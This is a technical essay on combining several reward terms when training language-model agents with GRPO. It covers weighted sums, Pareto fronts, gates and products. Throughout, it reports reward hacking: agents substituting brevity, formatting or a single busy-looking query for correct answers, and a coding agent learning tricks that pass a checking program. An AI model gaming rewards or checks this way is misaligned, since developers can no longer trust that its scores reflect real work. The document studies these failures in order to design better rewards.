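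With two terms, each outcome is a point on a graph, with accuracy on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical. Points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line whose slope is set by the weights, and higher totals lie on parallel lines further up and to the right. As the line moves outwards, the last achievable point it touches has the highest total. A weighted sum therefore finds only points that a straight line can touch from outside. If the front has a dent, no choice of weights makes the line touch the bottom of it.

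### Three behaviours

Suppose an agent has three fixed behaviours, and each behaviour's scores don't change between rollouts. Accuracy is the share of a task's questions that the agent answers correctly, and safety is the share of risky steps for which it asks permission. The weights are $w$ for accuracy and $1-w$ for safety.

| Behaviour | Accuracy | Safety | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.8w |
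| Cautious | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.8w |
| Balanced | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

None of the three behaviours dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. But no weights give the balanced behaviour the highest total. The totals for bold and cautious always average 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.5 or higher. Balanced comes closest with equal weights, where its total is 0.05 below theirs. If it scored 0.55 on both terms, it would have the highest total for any accuracy weight between about 0.44 and 0.56.

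GRPO turns this small difference in total reward into a large difference in advantage. With equal weights, a group of one bold, one cautious and two balanced rollouts has totals of 0.5, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.45. The bold and cautious rollouts each get an advantage of 0.87, and the balanced ones each get −0.87. GDPO ranks the rollouts the same way because both reward terms vary equally in this group.

### The argument against weighted sums

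The standard argument against linear scalarisation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer may want any compromise on the front, including one in the middle.
2. Maximising a weighted sum finds only outcomes that a straight line can touch from outside.
3. The front can have dents.
4. Therefore, some developers want a compromise that no weights will produce.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses this argument against the view that maximising a single reward is enough to produce intelligence. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) applies it to language models.

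The second premise follows from geometry, but the third is a claim about what agents can do and needs evidence. *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says only that non-convex Pareto fronts "may arise" when developers train language models on several objectives.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, reject the third premise for agents that can choose their actions at random. They prove that the set of average outcomes such agents can achieve is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two achievable outcomes stays inside the set. Every point on the set's Pareto front therefore has the highest weighted sum for some choice of weights. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that count for less the later they come.

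An agent can toss a coin before each rollout to choose between two behaviours. Its average outcome then lies on the line segment between the two behaviours' average outcomes, and changing the coin's bias can move it anywhere on that segment. Lu and colleagues' result is stronger because their agent can randomise each action separately, without having to remember a coin toss.

A language model samples its tokens at random, so the objection applies to it. The model could start a rollout by writing a plan to be bold or cautious, and then follow it. If it picks each plan half the time, it averages (0.5, 0.5), which dominates the balanced behaviour's (0.45, 0.45). The balanced behaviour was on the front only because the agent couldn't mix the other two.

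### Scoring the average and scoring each rollout

In half of its rollouts, though, the alternating agent asks permission for only a tenth of the risky steps. If the developer considers any rollout with a safety score below 0.4 unsafe, half of the alternating agent's rollouts are unsafe and none of the balanced agent's are.

Dornheim (2022), in *gTLO*, distinguishes two ways to apply a scoring function $f$ to a list of scores $r$:

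$$f\big(\mathbb{E}[r]\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[f(r)\big]$$

The left expression averages each term over many rollouts and then combines the averages, while the right one combines the terms within each rollout and then averages the results. The two are always equal for a weighted sum, so it gives an agent the same credit for being half safe every time as for being fully safe half the time. For most other functions they differ. If $f$ takes the lower of the two scores, the alternating agent gets 0.5 when scored on its averages but 0.1 when scored rollout by rollout. The balanced agent gets 0.45 both ways.

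Whether to average over rollouts or score each one separately depends on what the scores measure. The average is appropriate for costs that add up, such as money spent on tool calls, and the alternating agent is better on those. Scoring each rollout separately makes more sense when a careful rollout can't make up for a careless one.

If safety were pass or fail, a score of 0.45 would mean that 55% of the balanced agent's rollouts were unsafe, compared with 50% of the alternating agent's, so alternating would be better on safety alone. But if accuracy were also pass or fail, at most 10% of the alternating agent's rollouts could be both right and safe, because the bold behaviour is rarely safe and the cautious one is rarely right. For the balanced agent, the share could be as high as 45%. A developer who needs rollouts that are both right and safe can't tell from the average scores how often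 they occur.

Classical reinforcement learning assumes that rewards add up step by step, which makes it awkward to score whole rollouts with a non-linear function. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain therefore extend the standard equations to track time and the rewards accumulated so far. Non-linear scoring is much easier with GRPO, because the reward function can combine a finished rollout's scores in any way.

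### Ties and jumps

A compromise that a weighted sum can reach in theory may be hard to reach in practice, even for a developer who cares only about averages. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) describes the set of achievable averages as a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners. Almost every choice of weights selects a corner.

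Lu and colleagues use a small two-objective problem whose front has three corners. From the rewards they give, the best outcomes for each weight are:

| Weight on the first objective | Best outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | (4, 8.5) |
| Exactly 1/6 | Anything on the edge from (4, 8.5) to (6.5, 8) |
| Between 1/6 and 1/2 | (6.5, 8) |
| Exactly 1/2 | Anything on the edge from (6.5, 8) to (12.5, 2) |
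| Above 1/2 | (12.5, 2) |

The compromise (9.5, 5) is on this front, but it is optimal only at a weight of exactly 1/2, where it ties with every other outcome on its edge. Raising the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 nearly doubles the score on the first objective and cuts the second by three quarters.

The alternating agent has the same problem. With equal weights, bold and cautious rollouts get the same total reward, so a group that contains only these two kinds provides no training signal. The reward therefore doesn't keep the mixture near half and half.

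Fronts without sharp corners don't have these jumps, but evenly spaced weights still don't produce evenly spaced compromises. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) found that the selected points crowded near the two ends of a smooth convex front. NVIDIA's length-weight sweep looks similar, since all four weights produced models close to the short-answer end.

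### A penalty for drifting from the starting model

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model can remove the ties and jumps. For a single choice among fixed behaviours, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, give the solution exactly:

$$\pi(b) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)$ is the starting probability of behaviour $b$, $R(b)$ is its weighted total, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the three behaviours start out equally likely.

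| Accuracy weight | Best outcome without a penalty | Bold / cautious / balanced with the penalty | Average outcome with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | (0.1, 0.9) | 14% / 68% / 18% | (0.27, 0.71) |
| 0.5 | Bold and cautious tie | 38% / 38% / 23% | (0.49, 0.49) |
| 0.6 | (0.9, 0.1) | 68% / 14% / 18% | (0.71, 0.27) |

The outcome now changes gradually with the weight, and each weight has only one best mixture. Jiang and colleagues prove that both properties hold more generally for this kind of penalty, and Lu and colleagues prove the same for a bonus that rewards random choices.

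The smoothness reduces performance somewhat. With equal weights, the average outcome is (0.49, 0.49) instead of (0.5, 0.5), and a stronger penalty would lower it further. A weaker penalty brings the jump back. With $\beta$ at 0.01, moving the accuracy weight from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the share of bold rollouts from 50% to 83%.

The starting model also matters. If it was balanced in 90% of rollouts and split the rest evenly between bold and cautious, training with equal weights and a $\beta$ of 0.1 leaves it balanced in about 85%. The penalty can therefore preserve a compromise that no weights would produce on their own, as long as the starting model already produced it.

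### What a finite network can represent

Lu and colleagues' proof covers the set of all possible policies. A neural network with a fixed number of parameters can represent only some of them, so the set of outcomes it can reach may still be non-convex.

*Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proves that a weighted sum can recover the whole Pareto front for a language model. The proof assumes that the model can represent every distribution over responses and that training finds the best distribution for each set of weights. The paper calls these assumptions easy to satisfy, which seems optimistic for a method that trains only a small set of added parameters. Kubo and colleagues tested their method on neural networks but offer no theory for them.

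Still, a dent can exist between bold and cautious behaviour only if a network can produce each but can't alternate between them. Alternating seems easy for a large language model, though no theorem guarantees that it can.

Training can also miss a compromise that the network can represent. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) found that the gradients of different objectives opposed each other in 36% to 53% of training steps on simulated control tasks. Combining the objectives before the update shrank the advantages by 60% to 65%. They kept linear weights but applied them after limiting each objective's update separately, and found broader fronts than earlier methods did. Missing compromises in the results are therefore only weak evidence that the front curves inward there.

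### Aims that no fixed weights express

A weighted sum cannot express some aims, even when the set of outcomes is convex. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a reward that depends on just the current state and action can rank all policies as an aim requires only if the aim amounts to maximising a weighted sum of the objectives' averages. Apart from trivial cases, this rules out maximising the worst objective, giving one objective strict priority over another, and maximising one objective subject to a minimum on another.

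The three behaviours show why no reward can capture the goal of maximising the worst average. Bold and cautious both have a worst average of 0.1, so the reward would have to score them equally. An agent that alternates between them gets the average of their rewards, which is the same score. But its worst average is 0.5, so it should rank higher.

Under strict priority, safety comes first and accuracy only breaks ties. A developer might try to achieve this by scoring accuracy from 0 to 1 and subtracting 2 for any unsafe act. Every safe rollout then scores higher than every unsafe one, but an agent that is sometimes unsafe can still have a higher average than one that never is. An agent with 90% accuracy that does something unsafe in 1% of rollouts averages 0.88, while one with 50% accuracy that is always safe averages 0.5. The penalty would have to exceed 40 for the safe agent to score higher.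 If the rate of unsafe acts were 0.1%, it would have to exceed 400, and no finite penalty is large enough for every rate. Vamplew and colleagues also give strict priority as an example of a preference that a scalar can't represent.

Developers can still give one term limited priority within each rollout by capping the other at a small value. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains a search agent on answer quality, from 0 to 1, plus a bonus of up to 0.25 for retrieving useful documents. A fully correct answer therefore always scores higher than a completely wrong one, but a partly correct answer can score lower than a worse one. For example, an answer worth 0.3 with the full bonus totals 0.55, which is more than an answer worth 0.5 with no bonus.

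Skalse and Abate's result depends on their definition of expressing an aim, which requires the reward to put all policies in the right order. If the reward only had to make one chosen policy the best, a suitable reward would exist for any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation. They prefer the stricter test because training rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the imperfect ones matters.

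*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates weights for maximising the worst average in a given problem by searching for those that minimise the highest achievable total. In the three-behaviour example, the highest total is the larger of $0.1 + 0.8w$ and $0.9 - 0.8w$. It is lowest at $w = 0.5$, where it equals 0.5, the highest worst average the agent can achieve. But with those weights, bold and cautious have the same total as the mixture, so the weights alone don't make the agent mix them.

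These results apply to averages. A developer can still score each rollout by its lowest reward term, which makes the balanced behaviour the best of the three.

### Tchebycheff scalarisation and other formulas

The usual alternative to a weighted sum is Tchebycheff scalarisation, which judges an outcome by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal. In the form that Zhong and colleagues use, training maximises

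$$\min_i\; \lambda_i\,(J_i - z_i)$$

where $J_i$ is the average score on term $i$, $\lambda_i$ is its weight, and $z_i$ is an ideal value at least as high as the agent can reach. Lines of equal value have a right-angled corner instead of being straight, and the corner can reach into a dent. With an ideal of (1, 1), the balanced behaviour beats the other two for any accuracy weight between about 0.38 and 0.62.

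*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* lists several other functions, including the lowest score, $\min_i r_i$, and the geometric mean, $\sqrt[n]{r_1 r_2 \cdots r_n}$. Here are the results for the example, with weights of 0.5 where the formula has them:

| Function | Bold or cautious | Balanced | Alternating, scored on its averages | Alternating, scored by rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
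| Weighted sum | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Geometric mean | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Tchebycheff | −0.45 | −0.28 | −0.25 | −0.45 |

Replacing the weighted sum with another function isn't enough to make an agent behave well every time. All three alternatives still give the alternating agent a higher score than the balanced agent when they are applied to average rewards. They give the balanced agent a higher score only when they are applied to each rollout separately.

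The alternatives to a weighted sum also have problems. If the reward is the lowest of the scores, and every rollout in a group deletes a file and gets the minimum safety score, then all of them get the same reward and the model learns nothing from their differences in accuracy. Tchebycheff scalarisation can also give an outcome the same score as one that dominates it, because it ignores improvements in any term except the worst. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) adds that the sudden switch from one worst term to another slows training, so that halving the error takes about four times as many steps.

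A smooth version avoids the sudden switch. Kubo and colleagues write it as

$$u(f, \omega) = -\tau \log \sum_k \exp\!\left(\frac{\omega_k (I_k - f_k)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $f_k$ is the average on term $k$, $\omega_k$ is its weight, $I_k$ is its ideal value, and $\tau$ sets the amount of smoothing. As $\tau$ shrinks, the formula approaches ordinary Tchebycheff scalarisation, and as $\tau$ grows, its preferences approach those of a weighted sum.

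Each training step then works like a weighted sum with recalculated weights. With equal initial weights, an ideal of (1, 1) and a $\tau$ of 0.1, 98% of the effective weight goes to safety when the agent is bold, and the two terms get equal weight when it averages (0.5, 0.5). This pulls the agent back towards the middle, which a fixed weighted sum doesn't do. For problems with a finite number of states and actions, Kubo and colleagues prove that each set of positive weights gives one outcome on the front, that every outcome on the front can be reached with some set of positive weights, and that the outcome changes continuously with the weights.

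Choosing $\tau$ involves a trade-off. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) report in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* that non-smooth versions often make deep reinforcement learning unstable. Their method for robots increases the smoothing when the objectives' gradients conflict and reduces it when they agree.

These methods are most useful when the agent can't randomise. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation on resource-allocation problems designed to have non-convex Pareto fronts. Each trained policy runs deterministically, so it can't reach intermediate trade-offs by alternating between behaviours.

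### Experiments with language models

Experiments with language models have so far shown little sign of non-convex fronts. Zhong and colleagues trained single models that take a list of preferences as input, on problems with up to ten objectives, and reported convex fronts. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' theorem, but the fronts are built from averages, so they don't show how much individual responses vary.

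Uneven coverage is better documented. In *SURF*, Jiang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and another for faithfulness to the post. Both methods in the table below use weighted sums and a penalty for drifting. One spaces the weights evenly, and the other adjusts them during training to even out the gaps between outcomes. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible outcomes the results dominate.

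| Measure | Evenly spaced weights | Adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume (higher is better) | 3.76 | 4.03 |
| Variation in gap size (lower is better) | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Largest gap divided by smallest | 5.9 | 2.9 |

The gain in hypervolume is smaller than the variation between test batches, and the ratio of gaps is very noisy. The drop in gap-size variation is clearer. Choosing better weights therefore improved coverage without replacing the weighted sum.

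There is less evidence that a different function helps. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* scored responses on a dozen principles, such as factuality and toxicity, and combined the scores in seven ways, including a weighted sum, the lowest score and the geometric mean. For GPT-2-medium, a small, old model, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the results of all seven to those of a single reward model, but the differences among the seven were indistinguishable from noise. The test measured only overall preference, so two functions could have reached quite different compromises and still won equally often.

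Some agents may face little trade-off between objectives. *Harmony Harness* (2026) searched for better harnesses, the software that connects a language model to its tools, and used Tchebycheff scalarisation to cover non-convex Pareto fronts. On SecRepoBench, one of its benchmarks, the front contained only two harnesses early in the search. By the last generation, one harness was best on both objectives, so any positive weights would have selected it.

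## Adding terms or making one depend on another

A weighted sum adds the terms together, so an agent can make up for points lost on one term by gaining them on another. In the four-rollout example, rollout C gave a wrong answer after a single tool call but still received 0.47 for its tidy format and low effort. Rollout A gave a right answer after two calls and received slightly less on those two terms, 0.44.

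C still ranked last because a right answer was worth 1.0. The problem arises when an agent changes its habits over many rollouts. Suppose it gets 60% of its answers right by working carefully, with an average efficiency score of 0.2, and can raise that score to 0.9 by hurrying. With weights of 1.0 for accuracy and 0.5 for efficiency, the higher efficiency score adds 0.35 to the average reward, so hurrying increases the total as long as accuracy stays above 25%. Brevity, neat formatting and frequent tool use can all substitute for right answers in this way, because an agent can usually improve them even on questions it can't answer.

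A gate that gives the efficiency score only to correct answers increases the reward an agent loses when it trades accuracy for efficiency. Working carefully, at 60% accuracy, then averages a reward of 0.6 × 1.1 = 0.66, and hurrying averages more only if accuracy stays above about 46%. Wrong rollouts now earn nothing, but the agent can still increase its average reward by hurrying, even if it loses as much as 14 percentage points of accuracy.

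### Sums, gates and products

Let $a$ be the accuracy score, from 0 to 1, and $x$ the weighted total of the other terms. The common ways to combine them are

$$\text{sum: } a + x \qquad\qquad \text{hard gate: } a + \mathbf{1}[a \ge t]\,x$$

$$\text{smooth gate: } a + a\,\sigma(a)\,x \qquad\qquad \text{product: } a\,x$$

where $t$ is a threshold and $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ is the sigmoid function. The table applies them to three of the earlier rollouts and to a version of A whose answer is only half right. It uses the same weights for format and efficiency as before and a threshold of 1.

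| Rule | A: right, tidy, 2 calls | B: right, broken layout, 6 calls | Half-right version of A | C: wrong, tidy, 1 call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.44 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Hard gate | 1.44 | 1.12 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Smooth gate | 1.32 | 1.09 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Product | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0 |

Both gates and the product give C no reward because its answer was wrong. The product also scores B, which was right, below the half-right answer. Each term in a product acts as a gate on the others, so a low score for layout or effort can eliminate the reward for a right answer.

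A product works better when the second factor stays within a narrow range. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the task reward $R$ by a length factor:

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the response's length and $\bar{\ell}$ is the group's average length. With the chosen $\alpha$ of 0.33, the factor is 0.86 at half the average length, 0.75 at the average and 0.60 at twice the average. A right answer loses more than half its reward only if it is more than about three times the average length.

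They also work out how the two rules affect GRPO. Before the division by the standard deviation, a response's distance from the group's mean is

$$\text{sum: } (R - \mu_R) + \lambda(S - \mu_S) \qquad \text{product: } \mu_S(R - \mu_R) + R(S - \mu_S) - \sigma_{RS}$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ are the group's means, $\sigma_{RS}$ is the covariance of the two scores, and $\lambda$ is the weight on length in the sum. In the sum, being shorter than average earns the same credit whether the answer is right or wrong. In the product, $R$ multiplies that credit, so a wrong answer gets none.

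Li and colleagues found that task reward fell with every additive weight they tried, as the model quickly shortened its responses. With the product, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model improved from 52.4% to 60.1% on AIME 2024 while its average response shrank from 13,213 tokens to 7,923. GRPO with no length term reached 57.1% with 11,079 tokens. In the product, $\alpha$ acts much like a trade-off coefficient, although they present the product as a way to avoid one. When they raised $\alpha$ to 1.0, responses became much shorter and most of the accuracy gain disappeared.

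### Verma's five-term sum

Verma's search agent, a model with 4 billion parameters, shows substitution in a real training run. Its first reward with several terms was a plain weighted sum:

$$R = F_1 + w_g\,r_{\text{grounding}} - w_c\,r_{\text{cost}} - w_r\,r_{\text{redundancy}} - w_a\,r_{\text{action}}$$

$F_1$ ranges from 0 to 1 and measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. The grounding term rewards answers whose words appear in the retrieved passages. The last three terms penalise tool calls, repeated queries and malformed calls.

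| Step | Training reward | Held-out exact match | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | About 26.8% | Grounding improved |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | About 19.9% | Grounding about 88%, about one query per question |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Bad | Responses grew until the length limit cut them off |
| 1,416 | Collapsed again | Bad | Verma had doubled the length limit |

The figures for step 1,000 suggest that the agent learned to make one query and answer in the words of whatever came back, although Verma writes that it learned to search a lot and look busy. The one-query shortcut incurs small penalties and scores well on grounding, but it would lower accuracy because many of the test questions need two or three searches. Busy tool use did appear in another run, which rewarded $F_1$ alone and did not penalize extra calls.

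The fall in exact match is reasonable evidence of substitution, though perhaps not decisive. Verma's early evaluations used about 36 questions per dataset, which gives each six-dataset average a margin of error of about 6 points either way. If the two averages came from evaluations of that size, chance could explain a good part of the 7-point fall.

The collapse at step 1,416 is weaker evidence. Verma concludes from it that the structure of the reward was to blame. Doubling the length limit ruled out the old limit as the root cause, but it left possible causes other than the sum. The run with $F_1$ alone also collapsed, even though it had no other terms to substitute. A later run with an ungated sum didn't collapse, though its results were worse than the gated version's. Verma interprets these later runs as showing that gating improves the quality of training but isn't what prevents collapse.

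### F1 times sigmoid(F1)

Verma's remedy was to multiply all four extra terms by a gate:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,\big(w_g\,r_{\text{grounding}} - w_c\,r_{\text{cost}} - w_r\,r_{\text{redundancy}} - w_a\,r_{\text{action}}\big)$$

The gate is 0 when $F_1$ is 0, 0.05 at 0.1, 0.31 at 0.5 and 0.73 at 1. Over this range the sigmoid only moves from 0.5 to 0.73, so the gate is close to a straight line. Multiplying by $F_1$ alone, with slightly smaller weights, would have nearly the same effect.

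One of Verma's two reasons for preferring a smooth gate to a hard one is that a hard gate jumps from 0 to 1, whereas a smooth one keeps the reward differentiable and the updates stable. But the reward doesn't need to be differentiable, because REINFORCE and GRPO never differentiate it and only multiply the gradient by it. $F_1$ isn't a smooth function of the text anyway, since changing one word makes it jump.

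The second reason is sound, because a smooth gate gives a graded signal to answers that are partly right. Suppose two rollouts both have an $F_1$ of 0.6, but one is well grounded in its sources and the other is not. A hard gate with a threshold of 1 gives them the same reward, while the smooth gate gives the better-grounded one a reward that is higher by 39% of the difference in grounding. The agent can therefore learn to use its sources before it can answer perfectly. A hard gate also adds the extra rewards in full just above the threshold and not at all just below it, so a small scoring error there can change the total by their full amount.

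If accuracy is pass or fail, the smooth gate takes only two values, 0 and 0.73, so it is a hard gate with smaller weights.

Verma tested the design by removing or changing one part at a time, and not all of the runs finished:

| Change | How far it got | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $F_1$ only | Stopped near step 600 | Collapsed, with excessive tool calls |
| No gate | Completed | Survived, but did worse |
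| Constant gate | Completed | Worst of the changes to the reward's structure |
| No Clip-Cov | Completed | Survived, but progress zigzagged |
| No grounding term | Out of memory near step 618 | Grounding "appears essential" |
| No cost term | Paused near step 250 | Too early to say |
| No redundancy term | Not yet run | None |

Training the agent required both the gated reward and Clip-Cov, a technique that stops the model from settling too early on a narrow set of outputs. In the first of five versions with the gated reward, the model's entropy (how varied its choices are) fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps, and learning stalled.

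The constant-gate result is odd. If "constant" means that the multiplier ignored $F_1$, that run also used an ungated sum, only with different weights, and the difference between it and the "no gate" run would come from those weights or from chance.

The size of the gate's benefit is uncertain. The best gated version scored 66.7% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, when Verma tested it on about 36 questions, and 55.6% on 500. Two evaluations of that version with 500 questions per dataset gave overall averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not resolved the discrepancy. The ungated sum had reached 26.8% at step 500, between those two averages. The ablations favour the gate, but these figures don't establish that the gated agent became more accurate than the ungated one was at its best.

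### Penalties behind a gate

Verma's gate multiplies the penalties as well as the grounding reward, so only right answers are still penalized for wasteful searches. Wrong rollouts score 0 whether they make one search or ten near-identical ones. On questions the agent always gets wrong, the reward therefore doesn't discourage it from making more and more calls, as it did when $F_1$ was the only reward. If the penalties on a perfect answer exceeded its grounding reward by more than about 1.37, its total would be negative and a wrong answer would score higher.

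Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from Moonshot AI, used a length term that treats bonuses and penalties differently. In the form that Li and colleagues give, the score runs from 0.5 for the shortest response in the group to −0.5 for the longest:

$$s = 0.5 - \frac{\ell - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

A right answer gets $s$, and a wrong answer gets $\min(s, 0)$. Short wrong answers therefore earn nothing, and long ones still lose points.

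This doesn't fully prevent substitution, because GRPO only compares rollouts with one another. If every answer in a group is wrong, the shorter ones avoid the penalty and score higher than the longer ones, just as they would with a bonus. When Li and colleagues tried the method, training collapsed. They attribute the collapse to the lack of a gate, although the formula does withhold the bonus from wrong answers.

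Penalising wrong answers for length favours short wrong answers. A penalty is easier to justify for waste that could never have helped, such as a malformed call or an exact repeat of an earlier one. Verma later recommended roughly this distinction for web agents. Rewards for format and safety and a penalty for loops apply to every rollout, while efficiency and path quality count only after success or verified progress, meaning that a program has checked that the state of the web page changed.

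*StructReward* (2026), a paper on models that reason about images as well as text, also keeps format outside the gate:

$$R = 0.10\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.25\,r_{\text{right}} + 0.75\,r_{\text{right}}\,r_{\text{steps}}\,(1 + 0.15\,r_{\text{consistent}})$$

The steps term measures how well the reasoning matches a reference solution, and the last term checks that the final step agrees with the stated answer. A well-formatted wrong answer scores 0.10 however good its steps look. A well-formatted right answer scores 0.35 if none of its steps match and up to 1.21 if they all do. Most of the reward therefore depends on how the model reached the answer, but the model gets that part only if the answer is right.

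### NVIDIA's conditioned length reward

In NVIDIA's length-weight sweep, lowering the weight on the 4,000-token limit had little effect on over-long responses until the weight reached 0.25. Liu and colleagues then tried a gate, which they call conditioning. A response earned the length reward only if it was within the limit and also correct. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B with equal weights:

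| Test | Before training | GRPO, plain | GRPO, gated | GDPO, plain | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.3% | 53.1% | 57.7% |
| AIME responses over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 29.2% | 0.2% | 12.3% |
| AMC accuracy | 82.9% | 83.8% | 82.9% | 84.0% | 85.9% |
| Olympiad accuracy | 58.2% | 60.2% | 59.1% | 59.7% | 60.8% |
| Minerva accuracy | 49.8% | 53.2% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 53.4% |
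| MATH accuracy | 93.6% | 94.1% | 93.2% | 93.9% | 93.9% |

Under GDPO, the gate raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% but also raised the share of over-long answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. That seems a good tradeoff for anyone who cares about hard problems, since 12.3% is still far below the untrained model's 85.6%.

The same gate helped GRPO much less. GRPO's accuracy rose on AIME, stayed level on Minerva and fell slightly on the other three sets, and it produced more over-long answers than GDPO on all five. This is possibly because GDPO responds more strongly to rare successes, and short, correct answers to hard problems are rare at the start of training.

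The gate also made the effect of the length weight more predictable. With gating, lowering the weight from 1.0 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of over-long responses on both AIME and MATH. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, the gated length reward on that problem can average at most 0.2, so shortening those responses adds little reward and risks losing the accuracy reward.

### Multiplying the parts of a tool call

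Substitution can also happen inside a single term. Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, a paper unconnected with NVIDIA's work, describes an agent that helps financial advisers look up portfolios, funds and market data. Its correctness score is a product of three parts:

$$r_{\text{correct}} = S_{\text{name}} \times S_{\text{coverage}} \times S_{\text{parameters}}$$

$S_{\text{name}}$ is 0 if the agent invented a tool name and 1 otherwise, $S_{\text{coverage}}$ is the share of required tools that it called, and $S_{\text{parameters}}$ measures the accuracy of the values it supplied. If the agent calls every required tool with 90% accurate parameters but also invents a tool, the product of the three scores is 0, whereas their plain average is 0.63.

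Liu trained a 14-billion-parameter model with several versions of the reward and tested each resulting model on 500 real queries. Each training run started from a model already trained to imitate worked examples.

| Correctness score | Tasks completed | Tool-call errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail for the whole task | 82% | 21% |
| Three parts, added | 80% | 22% |
| Three parts, multiplied | 88% | 15% |

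The 8-point gap in completed tasks between adding and multiplying is unlikely to come from the choice of 500 queries alone, though results could also vary between training runs. According to Liu, adding let good parameter scores make up for choosing the wrong tool. The comparison with pass-or-fail scoring supports this, because scoring the three parts separately improved on it only when Liu multiplied the scores. Nobody else can repeat the test because the queries are private.

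Multiplying rewards can also leave too little signal for training, because a single zero removes all credit for the other terms. That didn't happen here. The share of rollouts with a correctness score above zero rose from 45% to 78% during reinforcement learning.

The complete reward still lets one score make up for another, because it adds correctness to format and efficiency scores worth up to 1 each, along with a penalty for breaking financial rules. A well-formed rollout that takes the ideal number of steps but calls none of the required tools scores 2, the same as a fully correct rollout that takes twice as many steps as needed.

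Multiplying rewards can also protect against a flawed accuracy check. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a program that checks the answer with a discriminator, a model trained to tell the agent's solutions from human ones. In a task of writing code for number puzzles, the agent could easily learn tricks that got past the checking program. Adding the two rewards still gave these tricks the program's reward, while multiplying them reduced the total to zero once the discriminator had learned to detect the tricks. In a bug-fixing task, the two rules performed about equally well, because even the sum encouraged the small edits that human programmers make.

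### Amazon's asking bonus

A gate can also block the behaviour it is meant to encourage. Amazon reported such a case in *Custom reward functions for multi-turn reinforcement learning with Amazon Nova Forge* (August 2026), where it trained its Nova Lite 2.0 model to ask questions before writing code. Each of 500 programming requests left out important details, which a simulated user revealed only if the model asked. In each turn the model could ask a question or submit code. Submitting ended the rollout, and hidden tests scored the code.

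An early version of the reward gave a bonus for asking questions, but only if the final code passed the tests. It also rewarded shorter conversations. The model learned to guess in the first turn, its average reward stopped changing, and its advantages went to zero.

This sequence follows from how GRPO calculates advantages. The code almost never passed, so rollouts that asked and rollouts that guessed both earned nothing for accuracy or for asking. Only the length of the conversation differed, so it alone determined the advantages. Guessing immediately kept the conversation as short as possible, so training favored it. Once every rollout did that, all the scores were the same and learning stopped.

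Amazon gated the asking bonus on success when it should have gated the efficiency term. Asking helps the model write correct code, but failed rollouts earned no bonus for it. They could still earn the efficiency reward for saving turns, which competes with asking. If Amazon had swapped the two, failed rollouts would still have taught the model to ask.

The revised reward was an ungated sum. It gave 1.0 for passing all the tests, 0.6 for asking in the first turn and later submitting code, −0.4 for submitting code in the first turn, and up to −0.1 for repetition. Leaving repetition aside, the totals are:

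| | Code passes every test | Code fails every test |
|---|---|---|
| Asked first | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Guessed at once | 0.6 | −0.4 |

A rollout that asks first and fails every test now scores the same as a lucky guess that passes them all. Amazon accepted this trade-off to teach the model to ask, and the share of rollouts with a clarifying question rose from 34% to 96%. Code correctness barely changed, but a fault in the test program had given every rollout the same correctness score, so we can't tell from this run whether asking led to better code. Amazon attributes the early failure to the difficulty of the tasks, but if the same fault was already present, no code could have passed the gate.

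The model gets the new asking bonus only if it eventually submits some code. Otherwise it could collect the bonus by asking questions forever. This condition causes no trouble because the model can always meet it.

### How often the gate opens

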